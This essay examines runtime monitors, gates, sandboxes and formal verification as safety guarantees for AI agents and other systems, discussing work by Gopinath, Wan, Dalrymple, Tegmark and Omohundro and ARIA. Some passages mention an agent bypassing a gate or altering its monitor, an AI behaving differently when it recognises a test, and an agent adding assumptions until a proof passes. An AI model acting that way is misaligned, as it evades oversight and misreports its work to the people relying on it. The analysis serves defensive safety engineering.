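A monitor can respond to a violated assumption only if it can detect the violation. Aniculăesei tested the approach on a real robot in a hospital ward, which had few of the reflective surfaces that can confuse a robot's sensors. In buildings with more of them, the monitor might receive wrong speeds or miss an obstacle. Gopinath therefore wants monitors to distinguish whether an assumption holds, is violated or has an unknown status. If a sensor stops sending data, the status is unknown, and the system should not continue as if the assumption held.

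The alarm also has to come early enough. In two of Aniculăesei's examples, an obstacle in a neighbouring lane exceeds the speed limit and triggers the monitor. In one, the robot starts braking immediately. In the other, it starts one step later. The table shows the robot's speed and its distance from another obstacle, which is approaching in its own lane:

| Steps after alarm | Braking immediately | Braking one step later |
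|---|---|---|
| 0 | speed 3, distance 18 | speed 4, distance 18 |
| 1 | speed 2, distance 12 | speed 3, distance 11 |
| 2 | speed 1, distance 7 | speed 2, distance 5 |
| 3 | speed 0, distance 2 | speed 1, distance 1 |

The robot that brakes late is still moving when the obstacle comes within 1 unit, so it violates the safety property. The monitor raises the alarm at the same time in both cases, but the thesis leaves open how a system should respond to alarms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the response and its deadline for every monitored condition, along with the signal, how often it updates, the threshold and who is responsible.

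Gopinath points out that a check at one moment does not show that the assumption will hold until the next. Engineers need a limit on how fast things can change. Suppose a quantity changes by at most r per second, the monitor checks it every Δ seconds, and the fallback takes τ seconds to work. The alarm then has to go off while the quantity is still at least

r(Δ + τ)

away from its limit. If water rises by up to 2 centimetres per second, the monitor checks every 5 seconds, and a valve needs 10 seconds to close, the margin is 30 centimetres. Monitors that include a model of continuous change can also cover the time between measurements, as *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) explains. But if an assumption can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action, periodic checks cannot protect against it.

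The fallback must also work after the assumption has failed. One proof for the water tank assumed that the pump never fails two steps in a row. A monitor for double failures would raise the alarm too late, because the tank can overflow in the same step as the second failure. The system would have to respond to the first failure, and running the pump would be a poor fallback because it may fail again. The system could close an inlet valve instead, as long as the valve does not share the pump's power supply.

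False alarms can be dangerous too. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset while the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. Rushby recounts that automatic error detection treated the roll rate as implausible, although it was correct, and reset a data connection, which left the pilots without instruments. The designers had assumed that an aircraft would not roll so fast, and had chosen a response suited to a broken sensor. Rushby concludes that if a monitor can switch a system to another mode, the safety of the whole system depends heavily on the monitor being right.

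### When two situations look alike

A gate may receive the same observations in a safe situation and a dangerous one. While the first theorem of Wan and colleagues shows what a reliable gate can guarantee, their second theorem limits how reliable any gate can be in this case. Suppose an action is safe in situation x but unsafe in situation x′. The theorem relates three quantities:

- α, the risk, is the probability that the gate permits an unsafe action in x′.
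- β, the lost usefulness, is the probability that the gate refuses the action in x, where it would be safe.
- δ, the distinguishability, is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of observations. It is 0 if the observations are equally likely in both, and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In x, the gate permits the action with probability 1 − β. Its decision depends only on its observations and perhaps some random choices, so the probability that it permits the action in x′ is at most δ lower. The gate therefore permits the unsafe action in x′ with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

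If the distinguishability is 0.1 and the gate permits the useful action 90% of the time, then β is 0.1 and the risk in the other situation is at least 0.8. Reducing this risk to 0.01 without refusing the useful action more often would require a distinguishability of at least 0.89.

The tank whose sensor may read 1 too low is an example. If the pump always works, "pump off" is safe at level 3 but not at level 4. Suppose the sensor always reads 3 at level 3, but at level 4 it reads 3 90% of the time and 4 otherwise. The distinguishability is 0.1. If the gate permits "pump off" for 90% of readings of 3, it permits that action at level 4 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

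This is the risk when the water is at level 4, so the overall risk is much smaller if the water rarely gets there. That argument requires a reliable estimate of how often the dangerous situation occurs, and it fails if an attacker can deliberately cause the situation.

Taking more readings helps only if the sensor can detect a difference between the two situations. Suppose the sensor's errors are normally distributed and its average reading differs between the two situations by a tenth of a standard deviation. A formula in the paper then implies that the gate needs at least 317 readings to reach a distinguishability of 0.89. If the readings follow the same distribution in both situations, no number of readings is enough.

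Wan and colleagues list three ways to stay safe without telling the situations apart. Engineers can exclude the dangerous situation by design, for example by fitting an overflow drain that keeps the water below level 4. The gate can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as "pump on", though the pump then runs more often than necessary. If no action is safe in both, the gate has to hand over to the fallback. For example, if the pump might fail in the next step, even "pump on" could cause an overflow at level 4, so the fallback could be a valve that shuts off the inflow, which would be safe at both levels.

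The theorem also applies to people's intentions. An honest employee preparing a mailing and a dishonest one hoping to sell the company's customer list can send an agent exactly the same request for it. If the gate grants 90% of the honest requests, it also grants at least 90% of the dishonest ones. The company could store the list where the agent has no access, or let the agent send the mailing without revealing the addresses. It could also pass such requests to a manager, who might know whether anyone has planned a mailing.

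### Slow drift and sudden change

A monitor is most useful when an assumption fails gradually. Suppose a proof assumes that a car can brake at 5 m/s² or more. New brakes achieve 6 m/s² but lose 0.05 m/s² each month, so they reach the limit after 20 months. Monthly tests would reveal the decline long before then.

But if the car drives onto spilled oil, its braking might suddenly drop to 2 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s would then take 100 metres instead of 40, and an alarm when the wheels begin to slip would not shorten this distance. The car would have needed to drive more slowly or leave more room beforehand. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on self-improving robots, concludes that restrictions must take effect while recovery is still possible. The guarantee does not cover sudden changes beyond the assumed limits.

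Drift may first appear as a loss of safety margin. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists signs such as repeated replanning, tasks taking longer and more frequent interventions by a safety filter, which can occur without any single event being a failure. But if a gate starts refusing more actions, either the agent or the environment may have changed, and only a change in the environment can invalidate the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing updated and unchanged systems under both stable and changing conditions, which can help separate the two causes. They also recommend logging proposed and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections can hide how unsafe an agent has become.

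A monitor trained on an agent's past behaviour may no longer work after an update to the agent, because the new version encounters different situations. Engineers then need new data to recalibrate the monitor. If they instead raise the alarm threshold to reduce interruptions, they may hide a decline in safety.

Another approach is to revise the environment model during operation. Zhou and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer (2019) that discards candidate models when they contradict what the system observes. The method's safety result requires an accurate model to remain among the candidates. For the GitHub tool, an engineer could include versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the server, but not a future version whose behavior nobody expects.

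### What a sandbox costs

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains that in computer security, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources. This lets engineers enforce many assumptions that they would otherwise have to monitor. For example, an agent that can access only a copy of a folder cannot delete the original.

The engineers then have to make assumptions about the sandbox itself. Singh and colleagues note that containers, a common way of isolating programs, depend on the configuration of the host computer and the origin of the software inside them. These assumptions are still easier to check than assumptions about the whole internet, because engineers configured the sandbox.

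A sandbox can also stop the agent from doing its job. Gopinath expresses the two demands in one formula:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

Here L_system is the set of all runs the system can produce, L_min contains the runs it must be able to produce, and L_max contains the runs it is allowed to produce. A sandbox that blocks everything keeps L_system within L_max but excludes runs that L_min requires. For instance, cutting off an invoice-paying agent's access to the bank prevents correct payments as well as wrong ones.

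The company could let the agent pay each recipient up to €100 per day, which would cover small invoices. The guarantee would then depend on the bank's software, and the gate could not distinguish a genuine invoice from a good forgery. Alternatively, the agent could prepare payments for a person to release. This would help with forgeries only if the person had information that the gate lacked, for example from a phone call with the supplier.

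Developers also use sandboxes to test agents before deployment, but good behaviour there is weak evidence about situations the sandbox leaves out. In an example by Singh and colleagues, engineers test a warehouse robot on a stand where a safety relay stops it if it presses too hard. The test does not include contact with people, so that risk remains. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. The assumptions enforced in a sandbox also no longer hold once the agent leaves it, unless the company enforces them in deployment too.

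### When an agent can get around the gate

Gates and sandboxes protect only against actions that pass through them, which is why Wan and colleagues need the no-bypass condition. If a bypass exists with probability p, and the agent always uses it to cause harm, the probability of a violation is at least p. In the earlier tank example, the probability of an overflow in a year was at most 0.003 for any agent. With a 1% chance of a bypass, the worst agent could raise that probability to at least 0.01.

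A monitor offers little protection if the agent has permission to change it. Engineers can run the gate and monitors, and store the logs, under accounts the agent cannot use, preferably on a separate machine. Zhou and colleagues add that instructions in external content must not be allowed to change safety requirements or disable stopping mechanisms.

A company can also look for bypasses by comparing the gate's log with an independent record. If a bank statement contains a payment that the gate never permitted, the agent or someone else made it without going through the gate. This check cannot recover the money, but the company can then block further payments.

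Blocking every route to a forbidden action is harder when the agent talks to people. An agent that isn't allowed to transfer €500 could ask a colleague to do it, and a gate on the payment tool would not detect the request. The company could extend the gate to messages, but it would then have to assess what each message might lead someone to do.

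## Could the same method give guarantees for general AI systems?

Engineers build most gates for one kind of work, such as steering a car or paying invoices. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get similar guarantees for AI systems that can do almost anything. Such a system would affect the world only through outputs that a verifier has approved, so nobody would have to understand the AI itself.

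### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or up to a stated probability. In the formula C ∥ E ⊨ P, the world model is E and the specification is P. Dalrymple and colleagues say that E should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

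They grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that experts have fully checked | 5: none, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in any situation |
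| Verifier | 0: no measurable guarantee | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or higher. The verification of BesW reaches level 9, which includes proofs too long for people to read, but its specification is at level 3. Its world model is below level 4, which would require a proof that the model includes everything the laws of physics permit.

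Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such guarantees. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports using models, but bridge builders don't usually face an opponent who searches their calculations for mistakes.

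### Is proof the only path?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can reliably control. In its plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and rewrites them as ordinary software with a proof attached. Computers run software only if it has a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones also require one to operate. People write the specifications with help from AI.

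The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One checker that can handle most of mathematics has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as the AI didn't write the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. They conclude that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find.

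This is correct for an isolated computer whose finitely many states and rules engineers have described completely, although the proof may be too long to find. For a system in the outside world, the axioms include environment assumptions, so the lack of a proof means only that some environment permitted by the axioms leads to a violation. For example, the water tank has no safety proof if the axioms allow any sensor error, but a real tank with an accurate sensor and a working pump never overflows. A proof can also exist for a tank that does overflow, if the axioms wrongly exclude a sensor error.

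The theorem therefore doesn't show that systems without a proof will fail or that systems with one won't. A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If an adversary is looking for a weakness, engineers without a proof have less reason to believe there is none.

### Modelling a complicated world

Critics object that proofs apply to models, and that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs starting data, and a 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

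However, a safety proof doesn't always need a precise simulation. Suppose a weight of mass m slides without friction on a spring of stiffness k. Its energy

½mv² + ½kx² = H

stays constant, so its distance x from the rest position never exceeds √(2H/k). If the energy is at most 1 joule and the stiffness at least 200 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres. This holds for any starting position and speed with that little energy. The proof still assumes that nobody pushes the weight.

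Dalrymple and colleagues treat people similarly. They would specify a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to establish safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict exactly what someone will do, but the set must contain everything people might do. If the set is too broad, no useful system can be proved safe. A car, for example, can't be proved safe if other road users may behave arbitrarily.

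In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software testing tool, argues that the proposal only moves the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that its supporters spend their time directly analysing what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Testing a driverless car, for instance, assumes that other drivers won't later become more aggressive around such cars. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids assumptions. But engineers can write down only the assumptions that someone has thought of, so building the model requires the analysis that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

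They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because the AI needs to find only one way to cause harm, and can try another if the first fails, while a safety proof has to cover every way it could cause harm.

A world model can include uncertainty about itself. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever happened before. A property proved for n steps then holds with probability at least

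(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. To reach 99%, ε would have to be about 0.00001. Engineers would struggle to justify such a small number for a model of human behaviour. An adversary could also create the situations in which the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in normal use would not apply. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same objection to testing.

### What a DNA machine would have to prove

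These objections are more serious for some properties than for others. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to make a sequence only if given a proof that it is safe. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A more cautious rule would require much less biological modeling. The machine could reject any sequence that codes for a protein that might help a virus enter human cells. Biologists would then have to model how proteins interact at the cell surface, but not a whole body. The machine would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it might still make a sequence that codes for a poison.

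Alternatively, the machine could make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers would not need to model any biology to prove that it follows the list. The proof would remain correct even if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, or if a customer ordered several approved pieces and joined them elsewhere into a dangerous one.

| Property of the machine | What the world model has to include |
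|---|---|
| makes only approved sequences | the machine and ways to tamper with it |
| makes nothing that helps a virus enter human cells | also how the relevant proteins interact |
| makes nothing that harms anyone | also human bodies, other organisms and what customers do |

The objections about precision and missing data are weak for the first property, but for now they rule out proving the last. Dalrymple and colleagues include both kinds of goal: machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI that would judge any sequence's risk of harmful use.

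Some properties of software are also easier to guarantee than others. Engineers can prove that an agent sends another company's database only queries in the permitted format. To prove that no query triggers an unknown bug in the database, they would also need a model of the database. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who logs in with a stolen password satisfies this rule. It is harder still to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

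Even a narrow proof depends on the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that nearby cells change their contents. A proof that assumes reliable memory doesn't cover the attack. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs for the hardware too, which would require models of its physics and of the attacks against it.

### Probabilities, short periods and neural networks

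Supporters of guaranteed safe AI sometimes promise only a low probability of harm, but even a low probability adds up over many uses. A DNA synthesizer with a 1% chance of making a pathogen per order would make about 100 pathogens in 10,000 orders. To keep the chance of making even one in those 10,000 orders below 1%, the chance per order would have to be about one in a million. Repeated independent checks might achieve this for random faults, but not against a customer who keeps changing an order until it passes.

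Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying an AI's behaviour for a limited period. Unless it was verified again, a backup system would then bring it to a safe state. Shorter periods make the proof easier, but each proof also has to show that the system can still recover when the period ends. Otherwise the verifier could approve an action that is safe during the period but leaves no safe way to recover afterwards, such as switching off the water tank's unreliable pump at level 3.

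Another objection, as Hatfield-Dodds points out, is that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. This doesn't rule out a gate, which checks the network's outputs. The size problem matters more for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace most powerful neural networks with formally verified software. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

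Tegmark and Omohundro answer that neural networks are special because they can learn, and that ordinary software could run the learned algorithms just as efficiently. But someone first has to extract the algorithm from the network. They concede that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence to extract its own knowledge this way, and some researchers think waiting until then would be too late.

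Omohundro argues that engineers need not verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems with verification in mind. This is reasonable for a gate or a lock, but a company whose neural network works better than any program it can verify would have to give up performance. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a tool that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and have another program carry out the answers. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with hardware that cannot run unproved software, but all makers of powerful hardware would have to cooperate.

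### ARIA's change of plan

The British government's research funding agency ARIA has become less optimistic about such cooperation. It began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gates, which it calls gatekeepers.

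In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to verification tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

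The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier DARPA project had shown that formally verified software, including the seL4 operating system kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by test teams on real systems such as a helicopter. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to filter network traffic for internet-connected power grids and water systems.

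A firewall suits this method because engineers can prove that it passes on only permitted messages, whatever attackers send. Like the proof for the Princess Marijke locks, such a proof needs few assumptions about the environment. The proof doesn't cover a permitted message that contains a valid but harmful command.

ARIA's change of plan counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal as a practical path, since the proposal requires worldwide standards. But the change is not evidence that broader guarantees are impossible. The agency says its conviction is unchanged, and Ammann hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.

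### When proofs become cheap

Verification used to take a great deal of expert labour, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system, but AI is now changing this. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

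People still have to work out what the proved theorems mean. *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Number 10 blog, 2026) warns that a correct formal proof may not match every claim in the published papers. The attack is also easy to misunderstand. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, a group of cryptographers, 2026) explains that the result concerns how security grows as the systems are scaled up. Against the current American standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones.

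Ammann expects that as verification expands, the need for trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller has a 2% chance of a dangerous coding error and a 1% chance of a dangerous false assumption. Removing every coding error reduces the total risk from about 3% to 1%. More proofs from the same assumptions would not reduce the remaining 1%.

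Proofs that take little effort to produce also make it easier to hide a problem. An AI agent told to make a proof succeed could keep adding assumptions until they exclude every failing case, much as EPIcuRus can return an assumption that hides a bug. The proof checker would accept the result. A company can guard against this by setting the assumptions before the agent starts and having a person approve any change.

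But because proofs take little effort to produce, the company can also use them to find out which assumptions it needs. It can remove one assumption at a time and ask the AI for a new proof. With 100 assumptions, this takes 100 attempts, and removing every pair takes another 4,950. If the AI finds a proof without an assumption, the guarantee no longer depends on that assumption. If it finds none, the assumption may be necessary, or the AI may have missed a proof.

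### Can AI find the missing assumptions?

An assumption can be tested by removing it only if someone has written it down. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticise specifications and look for cases where two versions give different results. For the Maeslant barrier, it might find a situation where one version of a rule opens the gates in the dock door and another keeps them shut, then ask an expert which is right. Ammann wants tools that reveal unusual cases and hidden assumptions, but this is a goal that the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, has not yet achieved.

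The lattice papers provide some evidence from 2026 that AI can test assumptions. Claude's attack showed that the security of certain lattice systems against quantum computers grows much more slowly with their size than cryptographers had believed. However, cryptographers had already stated the underlying problem in exact mathematical terms, so Claude did not have to discover that security depended on it.

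Evidence from tool-using agents is less encouraging, because people had to correct and extend the rules that a language model drafted for Soteria. Those rules were part of the specification. Gaps in the world model may be harder to notice than gaps in the specification, because a company's policy doesn't have to mention how its tools can fail.

AI is most likely to help when the missing information is already recorded somewhere. A model with access to the Ariane 4 software and the Ariane 5 trajectory could compare them and detect that a number would become too large for the software. But no document records what a stranger who writes to an email assistant intends, or how a future version of a tool will behave. An AI could still flag these as risks, but engineers would need other evidence to set a limit on them.

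An untrusted AI can safely write proofs because a checker catches its mistakes, but no comparable checker can detect an assumption that the AI failed to mention. Researchers could measure how well an AI finds missing assumptions by deleting known ones from finished verification projects and asking the AI to identify them. Finding 95 out of 100 would be a reason to use the AI, but the test could include only assumptions that someone had already noticed.
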